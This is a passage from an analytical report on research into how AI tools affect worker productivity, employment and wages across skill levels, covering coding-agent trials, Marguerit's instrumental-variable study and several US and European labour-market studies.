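Only Microsoft supplied data on length of service. Its newer developers completed 39% more pull requests with the tool and its longer-serving developers 13% more, but the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. Length of service is also a rough measure of skill, since a recent hire may have written code elsewhere for twenty years.

Studies without random assignment find a different pattern. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, examined more than 30 million code changes by about 160,000 developers on GitHub. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, finds that Copilot raised the coding productivity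 of senior developers at American public companies, while juniors created more valuable projects. Ye argues that juniors turn to more creative work because code no longer proves their ability as well as it did.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next line; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete whole tasks alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows how the agents that work alongside developers affected commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project. The last column is the product of the first two.

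| Developers by earlier activity | Commits a week before | Effect of agents | Extra commits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | +217% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | +113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | +79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | +62% | 12.8 |

After developers adopted agents, the gap between the most and least active quarters narrowed in relative terms but widened in absolute terms. The most active quarter made about 52 times as many commits as the least active quarter before adoption and about 26 times as many afterwards, while the difference grew from about 20 commits a week to about 32. Activity is also an imperfect measure of skill, because some of the least active developers may be experts who rarely publish code.

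Trials of coding agents have produced conflicting estimates of even the average effect. A 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, while other studies report gains of 35–40%. Such results go out of date quickly. Among early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effect on commits rose sharply once a stronger model, Opus 4.5, became available.

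### Simple and complex tasks

In their review of experiments, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call a task complex if it meets at least three of four conditions: it needs specialised knowledge, its goal is unclear, its parts depend on each other, or it needs much background information. More than 70% of the experiments tested simple tasks, and weaker workers usually catch up on these. In an early example from 2023, Noy and Zhang asked 453 college-educated professionals to write short business documents such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and earned better grades, and the gap between stronger and weaker writers halved.

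A chatbot can produce an adequate press release for almost anyone, which helps poor writers more than good ones. Most participants with ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing. The gap between poor and good writers narrowed largely because the same tool was writing for all of them. An employer who noticed this might employ fewer writers.

On complex tasks, users more often have to judge whether the tool is right. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants, who work in the high tier. On a task to develop and market a new product, GPT-4 raised the quality of weaker consultants' work by 43% and of stronger consultants' work by 17%. On a second task, which was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

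In other trials AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Only the strongest university debaters gained from ChatGPT. Korean students with weak mathematics did worse with it, because they could not tell its correct answers from its plausible mistakes. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result among Kenyan entrepreneurs, where AI advice helped those whose businesses were already doing well and harmed the rest.

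AI can also help weaker workers most on complex work. In a trial with realistic legal tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview improved the work of weaker law students most. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that among physicians, another Zone 5 occupation, AI systems that write up consultations save the most time for those who are slow at paperwork. Who gains most seems to depend on whether the tool does the task reliably and, if it does not, whether the user can spot its mistakes. Better models may therefore let beginners catch up on tasks where they now fall behind.

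### One task, two levels of education

Cruces and colleagues come closer than most researchers to comparing preparation tiers. In late 2025, they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina the same business problem, and gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Participants had to read several sources, work out what had gone wrong and write a reply to their boss. The less educated group had finished high school but had completed less than half of a further degree. The more educated group had completed more than half of one.

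AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and by 0.83 in the more educated group. The gap between the groups fell by three quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. All participants then answered questions about the task without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, but the education gap among them was 0.20. Heavy users of the assistant scored well on the main task regardless of effort, but only those who had put in much effort did much better on the later questions.

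Haslberger and colleagues found no such narrowing in an experiment with 1,041 British adults, but there was no gap to close, because without AI the less educated participants did as well as the others.

The Argentine result suggests that people without degrees could do some office work that employers now give to graduates. It does not show that they could replace accountants or lawyers, because the task needed no specialist knowledge. It also does not show how much each group would gain in its own job, since everyone did the same task.

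### Narrower gaps within occupations, a wider gap between them

AI can help beginners catch up in every occupation and still widen the gap between tiers. The table gives invented figures for the value of an hour's work, assuming equal numbers of new and experienced workers.

| Worker | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer service representative | $16 | $20 | +25% |
| Experienced representative | $24 | $24 | 0% |
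| *Average representative* | *$20* | *$22* | *+10%* |
| New lawyer | $40 | $56 | +40% |
| Experienced lawyer | $60 | $70 | +17% |
| *Average lawyer* | *$50* | *$63* | *+26%* |

Without AI, an experienced representative or lawyer produces 1.5 times as much as a new one in the same occupation. With AI, the ratio falls to 1.2 for representatives and 1.25 for lawyers. But the average lawyer now produces about 2.9 times as much as the average representative, up from 2.5 times. If the two occupations swapped their percentage gains, that ratio would fall to about 2.2. Separate trials in a call centre and a law firm would find that beginners gain most whether the gap between the occupations widened or narrowed.

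We cannot tell from the real trials which case is closer to the truth. The 26% gain in software is larger than the 15% gain in customer support, but this does not show that AI helps the high tier more. The software figure counts pull requests and the support figure counts resolved issues, the tools were different, and neither figure measures the value of the work.

### More code, but few more products

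In software, a large gain in one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted all three generations of tools made 180% more commits, but worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. For autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%. Cui and colleagues also studied autocomplete, so the increase in pull requests they found probably led to a smaller increase in finished software.

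The explanation that Demirer and colleagues give is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort needed at the next stage. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that extra code is of little use without extra review. A simplified version of their model has two stages of equal weight:

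finished output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Code and review both start at 1. If code rises to 2.8, equivalent to 180% more commits, and review stays at 1, finished output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. If code rises to 2.8 and review rises to 1.5, output rises by 80%. In this model review is the scarce skill, so the rewards may go to the senior developers who check code rather than to the juniors who now write more of it.

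Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen quickly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly in Google's Play Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked. The additional apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and therefore understate what developers produce.

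### From output to pay and jobs

Workers may not earn more even when employers can sell the extra output. If new support agents become proficient in two months instead of six, more people can do the job well, and competition among them may hold down pay, as the theory of expertise predicts.

Pay depends on the employer's rules too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial at Alibaba in August 2024, in which 302 workers supervised an AI agent that handled some of their customer chats. Alibaba paid workers per chat, whether they or the agent handled it, so a worker who got through more chats could earn more. Every worker had the agent the day after the 17-day trial ended, and the trial could not show whether Alibaba would keep the same rate from then on.

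Trials are even less informative about hiring, because they compare people who already have the job. If a company later cuts a tenth of its support staff, with losses in both groups, comparing the groups may show no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer new agents quit once they had the assistant, but they had no data on wages or on whom the company hired. They point out that the company might respond by hiring more beginners or by developing systems that replace agents. Large gains for beginners in trials are therefore compatible with the fall in young workers' employment that some payroll studies report.

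Layoffs can also end a trial before it produces a clear result. Cui and colleagues left a second Accenture experiment out of their main estimate because a large layoff affected 42% of its participants. They do not link the layoff to AI.

For a similar reason, a trial cannot measure effects that come through prices and competition between firms. In a trial inside one law firm, lawyers with and without the tool face the same market, so comparing them cannot reveal the extra demand that lower fees bring, or the closure of rivals that cannot match those fees. The trial also includes only people in existing jobs, so it cannot count the jobs that other employers might create once the technology is cheap.

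## An instrumental-variable study of automation AI and augmentation AI, 2015-2022

Data on whole occupations can capture wider effects that workplace trials miss. Marguerit uses such data to estimate how AI that substitutes for labour (automation AI) and AI that enhances workers' output (augmentation AI) affected new work, employment and wages in the United States from 2015 to 2022.

The first version of the study is a paper from March 2025. Marguerit (2026) returned to the question with a different instrument in *Artificial Intelligence, Skills, and Labor Mobility*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Luxembourg. Both versions report harm to low-skilled workers and gains in high-skilled occupations. The abstracts give the direction of these effects but not their sizes or margins of error.

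### From forum posts to occupations

In the dissertation, Marguerit measures exposure to AI by matching descriptions of occupations to activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer technical questions. Questions carry tags, such as "machine-learning". LuxProvide's *How AI Is Redefining Competencies in Europe's Labour Market* (2025) describes a similar measure in a European study that Marguerit co-wrote. The researchers linked the number of questions under AI tags to the skills each occupation requires, which gave a yearly score for more than 400 occupations.

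A simple version of such a score multiplies the activity on each AI topic by how closely the topic matches the occupation, and adds the results. Suppose questions about speech recognition rise from 1,000 in 2015 to 3,000 in 2022, and questions about text classification rise from 2,000 to 3,000. The table uses invented match values and gives the scores in thousands.

| Occupation | Match with speech recognition | Match with text classification | Score in 2015 | Score in 2022 |
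|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representative | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Lawyer | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The representative's score more than doubles, while the lawyer's rises by 60%, because speech recognition grew faster and matters more to people who work by telephone. The score changes every year, unlike a one-off exposure rating, so a researcher can compare the same occupation before and after AI developed.

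Forum posts seem to reflect what programmers do at work. *The building blocks of software work* (2025) sorted tens of millions of Stack Overflow posts into detailed software tasks, which predicted the salaries and requirements in job advertisements. But Marguerit's measure also has to work for lawyers, call centres and warehouses. Programmers may ask thousands of questions about a speech system that no call centre buys, and a call centre may buy a finished product without any of its staff visiting the forum. The measure is therefore better at showing which AI tools developers are working on than which employers use. If employers adopt tools several years after developers start asking about them, some of the effects will fall outside the study period.

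The newer version of the European study, *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues, 2026), measures exposure differently, with an index that links AI's yearly progress in nine areas to the abilities each occupation requires. According to LuxProvide, the earlier version found that more exposed jobs required more social skills and a more varied mix of skills. Feimi and colleagues now find that AI reduces demand for social skills within exposed occupations by about 2.5% a year and narrows the mix. The new measure may not explain the change, because the sample also grew from 33 million to 75 million job advertisements, and comparing different occupations can give a different answer from following the same ones over time. Still, these findings depend on how researchers measure exposure and which comparisons they make.

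### Separating automation from augmentation

Marguerit cites *New Frontiers*, which separates automation from augmentation technologies by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. A patent counts towards automation if it resembles the description of a job's tasks, and towards augmentation if it resembles a description of what the occupation produces. For example, software that answers telephone calls resembles one of a customer service representative's tasks. A new kind of scan may replace none of a radiologist's tasks but add to what a radiology department can offer. Marguerit defines automation AI and augmentation AI in similar terms, so the 2015-2022 study may well separate them in a similar way.

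Technologies that fit both descriptions are hard to classify with any method based on wording. Software that finds relevant passages in legal documents does something lawyers used to do themselves, but it also improves the advice they sell. The wording cannot show whether a law firm will respond by taking on more cases or hiring fewer lawyers.

Measuring both kinds is still important. *New Frontiers* finds that occupations with more augmentation AI also tend to have more automation AI, and that the two have opposite effects on demand for labour. Suppose one extra point of automation AI cuts employment by 2%, one extra point of augmentation AI raises it by 3%, and occupations with an extra point of automation AI have 0.6 points more augmentation AI on average. A study that ignored augmentation AI would find that an extra point of automation AI cuts employment by only 0.2% (−2 + 0.6 × 3 = −0.2)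 instead of 2%.

Including both measures solves this problem but makes the estimates less precise, because few occupations score high on one measure and low on the other. If the correlation between the measures is 0.9, the margins of error are about 2.3 times as wide as they would be with no correlation. Estimates within a single skill group are even less precise because the group contains fewer occupations.

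### New work from O\*NET job titles

O\*NET lists alternative job titles for each occupation and updates the lists over time. In the dissertation, Marguerit uses these updates to identify emerging work, whereas *New Frontiers* uses lists of job titles from the census. Suppose that O\*NET lists 50 titles for customer service representatives, and a later release adds "chatbot trainer" and "customer experience associate". The list has grown by 4%, but only "chatbot trainer" clearly refers to a new task. The other title may be a new name for the same job.

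Employers have used many new titles of this second kind since the study period. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* cites an analysis by the job site Indeed that counted 822 common job titles mentioning AI in early 2026, about three times as many as in 2022. Most were outside technology, such as "AI marketing manager" and "responsible AI counsel". PYMNTS notes that such titles do not always describe new occupations. If employers were already using them this way on a smaller scale before 2022, AI would appear to have created more new work than it did, especially in professional jobs.

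New job titles are better evidence of new tasks when pay rises too, because an employer has little reason to pay a marketing manager more just for having "AI" in the title. Marguerit finds that augmentation AI increased both new work and wages in high-skilled occupations. This makes mere renaming a less likely explanation, although a shortage of skilled workers could also lead employers to offer higher pay and more attractive titles.

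Another problem, which Meisenbacher and colleagues point out, is that O\*NET updates its data infrequently. A job title that employers started using in 2016 might not appear in the database until 2021, so a researcher might link it to the AI of 2021. If O\*NET revised professional occupations more often than manual ones, they would also appear to gain new work sooner. Counting titles also does not show how many people hold them, so a large increase in new work may involve very few jobs.

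### The estimating equation

The design comes down to an equation of this general form, for occupation *o* in year *t*:

*Y*ₒₜ = *β* × *Aut*ₒₜ + *γ* × *Aug*ₒₜ + *μ*ₒ + *λ*ₜ + *ε*ₒₜ

- *Y* is the outcome, which is new work, employment or wages
- *Aut* and *Aug* are the occupation's exposure to automation AI and augmentation AI
- *β* and *γ* are the effects of one extra unit of each kind of exposure
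- *μ* covers anything about the occupation that stays the same, such as a licensing rule
- *λ* covers anything that affects every occupation equally in a given year, such as higher interest rates
- *ε* is everything else

Because developers do not choose at random which occupations to aim AI at, researchers first predict each exposure from the instruments, here called *Z*₁ and *Z*₂. For automation AI, with *a* and *b* as the strengths of the two links:

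*Aut*ₒₜ = *a* × *Z*₁ₒₜ + *b* × *Z*₂ₒₜ + occupation effect + year effect + error

A similar equation predicts exposure to augmentation AI. The researcher then replaces the measured exposures in the main equation with the predicted ones. Two kinds of exposure require at least two instruments, such as the development of automation AI abroad and the development of augmentation AI abroad.

Estimating the main equation separately for each skill group gives effects by tier. The abstracts refer to "low-skilled" and "high-skilled" occupations, not job zones, so Marguerit's low-skilled group may not match Zone 1-2. If the study sorted occupations by pay, for instance, a well-paid occupation in Zone 1-2 would count as high-skilled.

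### Results by skill group

There are eighteen possible effects, one for each combination of the three preparation tiers, two kinds of AI and three outcomes. The table shows the direction of those reported in the abstract of the 2025 paper.

| Skill group | Kind of AI | New work | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Automation | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Low | Augmentation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
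| Middle | Automation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Middle | Augmentation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| High | Automation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| High | Augmentation | Rises | Not stated | Rises |

The abstract states five of the eighteen effects. The dissertation's abstract reports the same two high-skilled results. It also reports that automation AI harms low-skilled workers, but does not name the outcome affected. Neither abstract gives a result for middle-skilled occupations, so the study does not clearly show whether AI continued the job polarisation of the computer era.

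The results do not show that automation AI harms only low-skilled workers. Suppose that one extra unit of automation AI lowers wages by 2.0% for low-skilled workers and 0.8% for high-skilled workers, each with a standard error of 0.8. The first effect is statistically significant and the second is not. But the difference is 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily arise by chance. A researcher would need to test this difference directly to conclude that low-skilled workers suffer more.

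The total effect on a tier depends on both the effect of one unit of exposure and the amount of exposure the tier has. In a hypothetical case, a unit of automation AI lowers wages by 2% in low-skilled occupations and by 0.5% in high-skilled ones. If exposure rises by half a unit in the low-skilled group and by three units in the high-skilled group, wages fall by 1% and 1.5% respectively. Marguerit concludes that AI may contribute to rising wage inequality. The size of any contribution depends on each tier's exposure to each kind of AI as well as on the effects in the table.

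The results are therefore consistent with the claim that AI augments high-preparation occupations and automates low-preparation ones. They indicate that some high-skilled workers gained from augmentation AI and some low-skilled workers lost from automation AI, but they do not show that high-skilled workers were mainly exposed to augmentation AI and low-skilled workers to automation AI.

### More jobs at lower pay

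Across all occupations, Marguerit's dissertation finds that automation AI raised employment but lowered wages, although a technology that replaces workers might be expected to reduce both. Under supply and demand, employment can rise while pay falls only if more people are able and willing to do the work at the old wage. For example, if employers want 2% more workers at that wage and 6% more people are available, the earlier calculation gives a 2% fall in pay and a 4% rise in employment.

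Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise gives one reason why more people would be available. If automation AI takes over the most expert part of a job, less expert people can enter it, as happened with inventory clerks. This would mean that automation AI had begun to weaken the scarcity that protects skilled workers' pay before ChatGPT was released.

Another possible explanation is a change in who holds the jobs. If an occupation has 100 workers who each earn $50,000 and employers add ten beginners at $35,000, employment rises by 10% and average pay falls by about 2.7%, although nobody has taken a pay cut. Only data that follow the same workers over time could distinguish this from a fall in individual workers' pay.

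The average result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that automation AI reduced employment in low-skilled occupations. Suppose these occupations have 40% of all workers and their employment falls by 3%. For total employment to increase, automation AI would have to raise employment across the middle and high tiers by more than 2% on average. The dissertation's results could also mean that automation AI harmed low-skilled workers mainly by lowering their pay, in which case no such offset is necessary.

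European data also point to growth in exposed occupations. Feimi and colleagues estimate that the average rise in AI exposure from 2018 to 2023 increased job advertisements in exposed occupations by 9% a year. Clerical support workers and professionals were the most exposed groups. However, the exposure index does not separate automation from augmentation. Advertisements also measure vacancies rather than jobs, so they rise when more people leave an occupation, even if it employs no more people.

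### Do the instruments isolate the effect of AI?

The two versions of the American study differ mainly in their instruments and in which results their abstracts give.

| | 2025 paper | 2026 dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | AI development in countries with few economic ties to the United States | Earlier computer-science research |
| Automation AI, all occupations | Not stated | Employment rises, wages fall |
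| Automation AI, low-skilled | New work, employment and wages fall | Harm to workers |
| Augmentation AI, all occupations | Not stated | New work rises |
| Augmentation AI, high-skilled | New work and wages rise | New work and wages rise |

The 2025 abstract gives no average effect, so the rise in average employment may not be a reversal. The two instruments could also produce different estimates without either being wrong, because they may measure the effects of different tools on different jobs. The instrument based on AI development abroad mostly captures the effects of tools that appear in many countries at once, while the one based on earlier research captures the effects of tools that grew out of academic work.

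Each instrument is valid only if it affects American jobs solely through AI. Weak economic ties limit the influence of American hiring on foreign developers, but they may also mean that progress abroad predicts American AI exposure less well, and this makes any flaw in the instrument more serious:

estimate = true effect + (instrument's effect on jobs by other routes ÷ instrument's effect on AI exposure)

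Suppose one point of AI exposure reduces employment by 1%, and each extra point of foreign AI development coincides with a further 0.2% fall for reasons unrelated to American exposure. If a point of foreign development raises American exposure by 0.8 points, the estimated effect of one point of exposure is −1.25%. If it raises American exposure by only 0.2 points, the estimate is −2%, twice the true effect.

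The pandemic is the most obvious source of such an error. In 2020 restaurants, hotels and shops closed in many countries, and developers everywhere had a new reason to work on online ordering and contactless checkouts. AI development abroad may therefore have increased for the same low-skilled occupations that were losing jobs in the United States. The year effect *λ* does not remove this problem, since the pandemic affected waiters much more than accountants. One way to check would be to estimate the effects for 2015–2019 alone. The pandemic is a less convincing explanation for the fall in low-skilled wages, because low-wage Americans received unusually large pay rises in 2021 and 2022.

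The pandemic could not have affected computer-science research from earlier years. The dissertation still finds harm to low-skilled workers when it uses this research as the instrument, so the pandemic's influence on foreign developers is unlikely to explain the whole result. Feimi and colleagues use the same idea in the European study, drawing on 10 million scientific publications that predate the hiring they examine. *New Frontiers* had used breakthrough innovations from two decades earlier for a similar purpose.

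The pandemic could also distort the dissertation's estimates in another way. Computer science is more relevant to office jobs than to restaurant jobs, and office workers were more likely to keep their jobs in 2020 because they could work from home. Occupations linked to more computer-science research may therefore have done better for reasons unrelated to AI, which could account for some of the increase in employment that the dissertation attributes to automation AI.

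Computer-science research also affects jobs through technologies other than AI, such as better databases, online shops and business software, which change the work of clerks and sales staff. If the study does not account for these technologies, it may attribute their effects to AI.

AI can also change who enters an occupation. In another chapter of the dissertation, Marguerit uses the same kind of instrument to study American bachelor's degrees from 2010 to 2022. Augmentation AI increased the number of graduates in exposed fields, attracted more able students and led colleges to open new programmes. Automation AI had no significant effect on the total number of graduates, but led colleges to close programmes and open fewer new ones.

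These results make the wage gains in high-skilled occupations harder to interpret. More graduates should push pay down, so a rise in pay despite their arrival would suggest strong demand. But if the new graduates are more able than earlier ones, they could raise average pay without any gain for workers already there. The first students to respond to the AI of 2015 would have graduated around 2019, so their arrival could affect only the later years of the study.

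The two instruments have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the results for low-skilled and high-skilled workers more credible. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies, because both versions cover the same country and years. If the method misclassified augmentation AI as automation AI, for example, changing the instrument might not correct the mistake.

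### What data ending in 2022 can say about generative AI

The study estimates the effects of a narrower technology than the one employers now have. Its data cover 2015 to 2022, so they include at most one month of ChatGPT use, as OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Most AI that employers used before then recognised speech and images, made predictions or sorted information. It could transcribe a customer's call or flag a suspicious payment, but few law firms had a tool that could draft a contract on request.

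Whether AI replaces workers or helps them still seems to matter with newer AI. Using records of generative AI use, Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* associates exposure to automating uses with 2.3% lower wages and exposure to augmenting uses with 2.5% higher wages. These figures are differences between jobs rather than changes over time, whereas Marguerit's study is designed to isolate AI's effect on pay.

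The kinds of workers AI can replace may have changed. A tool that found precedents for a lawyer in 2020 probably helped the lawyer produce better advice, whereas a later system that also writes the advice may replace some of the lawyer's work. The effect of automation AI on high-skilled workers therefore matters most for forecasts, but the abstracts do not state it separately.

Skill groups may also be less informative than they used to be. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that by June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. They find no comparable gap for experienced workers. A study of occupational averages could miss much of this change, because the averages combine beginners and experienced workers in the same occupation.

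Extending Marguerit's study beyond 2022 would also require a different measure of AI. Programmers now ask chatbots many of their questions instead of posting them on Stack Overflow, so fewer questions about AI on the site could mean that people are using AI more.

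## Other studies of AI and skill groups before ChatGPT

Several other studies cover roughly the same years as Marguerit's but measure AI differently, so they help show whether losses for low-skilled workers and gains for high-skilled workers appear under other methods. They too concern earlier AI, since nearly all their data predate ChatGPT. Some find gains for only a small group at the top, and others find no special advantage for high-skilled workers.

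### Regions that hired more AI specialists

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) compared 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties linked by commuting, over the decades 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. They had no direct record of how much AI each zone's employers used, so they counted the specialists needed to run it. From O\*NET's list of software that employers ask for, they picked 54 programs used for machine learning and data analysis. They identified 19 occupations that commonly require such software, including data scientists and software developers. They measured a zone's AI adoption as the growth in these jobs over a decade, divided by all its jobs in 2000. A zone with 100,000 jobs in 2000 that gained 400 AI jobs over the next decade would have adoption of 0.4%, about the average.

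A booming zone hires more people of every kind, including AI specialists, which could hide any jobs lost to AI. The researchers therefore use an instrument that combines each zone's mix of industries in 1980, which a local boom after 2000 cannot alter, with the national growth of AI jobs in each industry. For example, suppose a zone had 20% of its jobs in computer services in 1980 and 80% in clothing manufacture. If AI jobs grow nationally by 2% of employment in computer services and not at all in clothing manufacture, the zone's predicted exposure is 0.4%.

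With the instrument, extra AI jobs equal to 1% of a zone's initial employment reduced the share of its population in work by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 0.24 points without it. The larger estimate barely changed when the researchers left out the pandemic years. AI adoption also did not predict how employment had changed in the same zones between 1980 and 2000, so an older decline is unlikely to explain the result. About three quarters of the fall in employment was matched by a rise in people outside the labour force, and the rest by a rise in unemployment.

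The table divides the overall effect among groups of workers, first by their own education and then by the initial pay of their occupation.

| Group | Change in employment, as a percentage of population |
|---|---|
| Workers without a bachelor's degree | −1.64 |
| Workers with a bachelor's degree or more | +0.05 |
| Lowest-paid fifth of occupations | −0.75 |
| Second fifth | −0.92 |
| Middle fifth | −0.26 |
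| Fourth fifth | −0.28 |
| 80th to 89th percentiles | −0.42 |
| Top tenth | +1.04 |

The estimate for graduates is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the one for the lowest-paid fifth is significant only at the 10% level. Production workers, who here include builders and repairers, lost jobs whether or not they had degrees. The losses were largest among the lowest-paid, which does not fit job polarisation.

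Only the best-paid tenth of occupations gained, and the tenth just below it lost. Zones 4 and 5 extend well below the top tenth of the pay scale, so this is not evidence that high-preparation occupations gained as a group. Among graduates, employment rose by 0.58 points in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) occupations and fell by 0.53 points in other occupations, although the fall narrowly misses significance at the 10% level.

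### Advertisements for AI skills

Cao (2025), in *Essays on Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Market Outcomes*, uses American job advertisements and census surveys from 2012 to 2021 and finds that a similarly narrow group benefited. An advertisement counts as an AI posting if it contains at least one of 21 phrases, such as "machine learning", "big data" or "python". These postings rose from about 0.15% of all advertisements in 2011 to 4.58% in 2022.

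Cao classifies 428 occupations by their main type of task, treating manual occupations as low-skilled, routine occupations as middle-skilled, and occupations based on abstract tasks such as problem-solving as high-skilled. Cao then splits the high-skilled group into 30 occupations that often require AI skills, such as software developers, and 110 that do not, such as lawyers.

The table shows the estimated effects of a one-percentage-point rise in AI postings' share of all job advertisements in a state. Cao reports most effects relative to the low-skilled group, so the totals here add them to that group's estimate. The instrument combines each state's 2011 mix of occupations with AI postings for those occupations in other states.

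| Skill group | Jobs per 100,000 people in the average occupation | The same, with instrument | Hourly pay | The same, with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, with AI skills | +50 | +20 | +3.0% | +6.0% |
| High, other | +14 | −45 | +1.2% | +3.9% |
| Middle | −3 | −82 | −0.4% | +1.5% |
| Low | −6 | −92 | +0.5% | +1.0% |

The instrument hardly changes the groups' ranking for jobs, and Cao emphasises the widening gap between the first group and the others. But it changes the totals a great deal. Both high-skilled groups gain jobs without the instrument, but only the one with AI skills does when it is used, and the other high-skilled occupations then lose jobs along with the middle and low groups. Of these totals, Cao gives a margin of error only for the low-skilled loss, which is significant.

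The relationships also become insignificant when Cao measures AI postings separately for each broad occupation in each state. The main results therefore depend on comparing whole states. A technology boom in California could increase both AI postings and engineers' pay without AI causing other occupations to fall behind. The instrument reduces this problem but may not remove it, since states with many engineers in 2011 could have grown differently for other reasons.

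Cao's groups also match preparation tiers poorly. The middle group contains 257 of the 428 occupations, including registered nurses, barbers and order fillers, which require very different amounts of training. The low-skilled group contains only 31.

### Specialists counted among the winners

Both American studies measure AI by employers' demand for AI specialists, and both find that occupations with many such specialists did well. This result follows partly from how AI is measured. Bonfiglioli and colleagues count AI jobs in both AI adoption and total employment, so hiring a data scientist raises both.

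By a rough calculation, the AI jobs themselves could account for most of the estimated 0.58% gain for graduates in STEM occupations and about half of the 1.04% gain in the top tenth of occupations. If half the population has a job, a zone that adds AI jobs equal to 1% of its employment adds jobs equal to 0.5% of its population. The true shares of the gains are probably smaller, because some AI specialists have no degree and some, such as computer support staff, are not among the best paid.

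Bonfiglioli and colleagues defend counting AI jobs by arguing that there are still few of them, about 0.2% of national employment in 2020. But average adoption of 0.4% of initial employment per decade is too high to be consistent with that share, so one of the two figures must be wrong. If the national share is wrong, there are too many AI jobs to ignore.

Cao's study has a related problem, because when a bank advertises for a developer who knows Python and fills the post, AI postings and employment in the AI-skilled group both rise. The gains therefore show that employers wanted people who could build and run AI, but they are little evidence of how AI affects a lawyer or an accountant who only uses it.

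The low-skilled losses are more informative, because hiring a data scientist does not automatically reduce the number of cleaners or machine operators. These losses are consistent with Marguerit's finding for automation AI, although neither American study separates AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them.

### Exposed occupations in Europe

Studies based on what AI could do, rather than on who builds it, avoid counting the same jobs twice. In *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe*, Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2024) used labour force surveys to follow occupations in 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019. They ranked the occupations by AI exposure using two scores. One, from Edward Felten and colleagues, links AI's progress in applications such as translation and image recognition to 52 human abilities, and those abilities to the occupations that need them. The other,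 from Michael Webb, compares the wording of AI patents with descriptions of job tasks.

Albanesi and colleagues found that ranking 25 places higher on a 100-place scale of AI exposure was associated with a 2.6% increase in an occupation's share of employment on Webb's measure and a 4.3% increase on Felten's. They also divided occupations into thirds by workers' education. In the most educated third, the increases were 3.1% and 6.6%, so an occupation that began with 2% of all jobs would end with about 2.06% or 2.13%. They found no significant association in the other two thirds, and little relationship between exposure and relative wages.

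The two scores often differ on which occupations are exposed, and the correlation between their rankings is only 0.20. Webb's score puts livestock farmers at the top and university teachers at the bottom, while Felten's puts mathematicians at the top and cleaners at the bottom. The employment result is more convincing because it appears with both scores, but Albanesi and colleagues do not treat it as causal. European employers may have wanted more educated workers for reasons unrelated to AI, and many of those workers were in exposed occupations.

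The lack of losses in the bottom third is harder to reconcile with Marguerit's results. Scores of this kind can cover both AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, so the two effects may cancel out. Slower adoption in Europe is another possible reason, and employment protection may have delayed job cuts. Albanesi and colleagues find that the strength of the association varies between countries with the pace of technology diffusion, education, competition between firms and employment protection.

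### German wages by requirement level

Özgul and colleagues also used Webb's scores, but followed the wages of individual German workers from 2012 to 2019. Wages grew about 2.3 percentage points more over the seven years for workers whose occupation was one standard deviation more exposed to AI. If AI mainly helped the highly skilled, this difference should have been largest in expert jobs.

The table shows the extra wage growth, in percentage points, at each of the four official requirement levels. The first column adjusts only for the worker's starting wage. The second also adjusts for education, age, employer, region, industry, broad occupation, task type and exposure to robots and software.

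| Requirement level | Starting wage only | All adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled and semi-skilled | +4.7 | +1.6 |
| Skilled | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Complex | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Highly complex | −0.2 | +0.6 |

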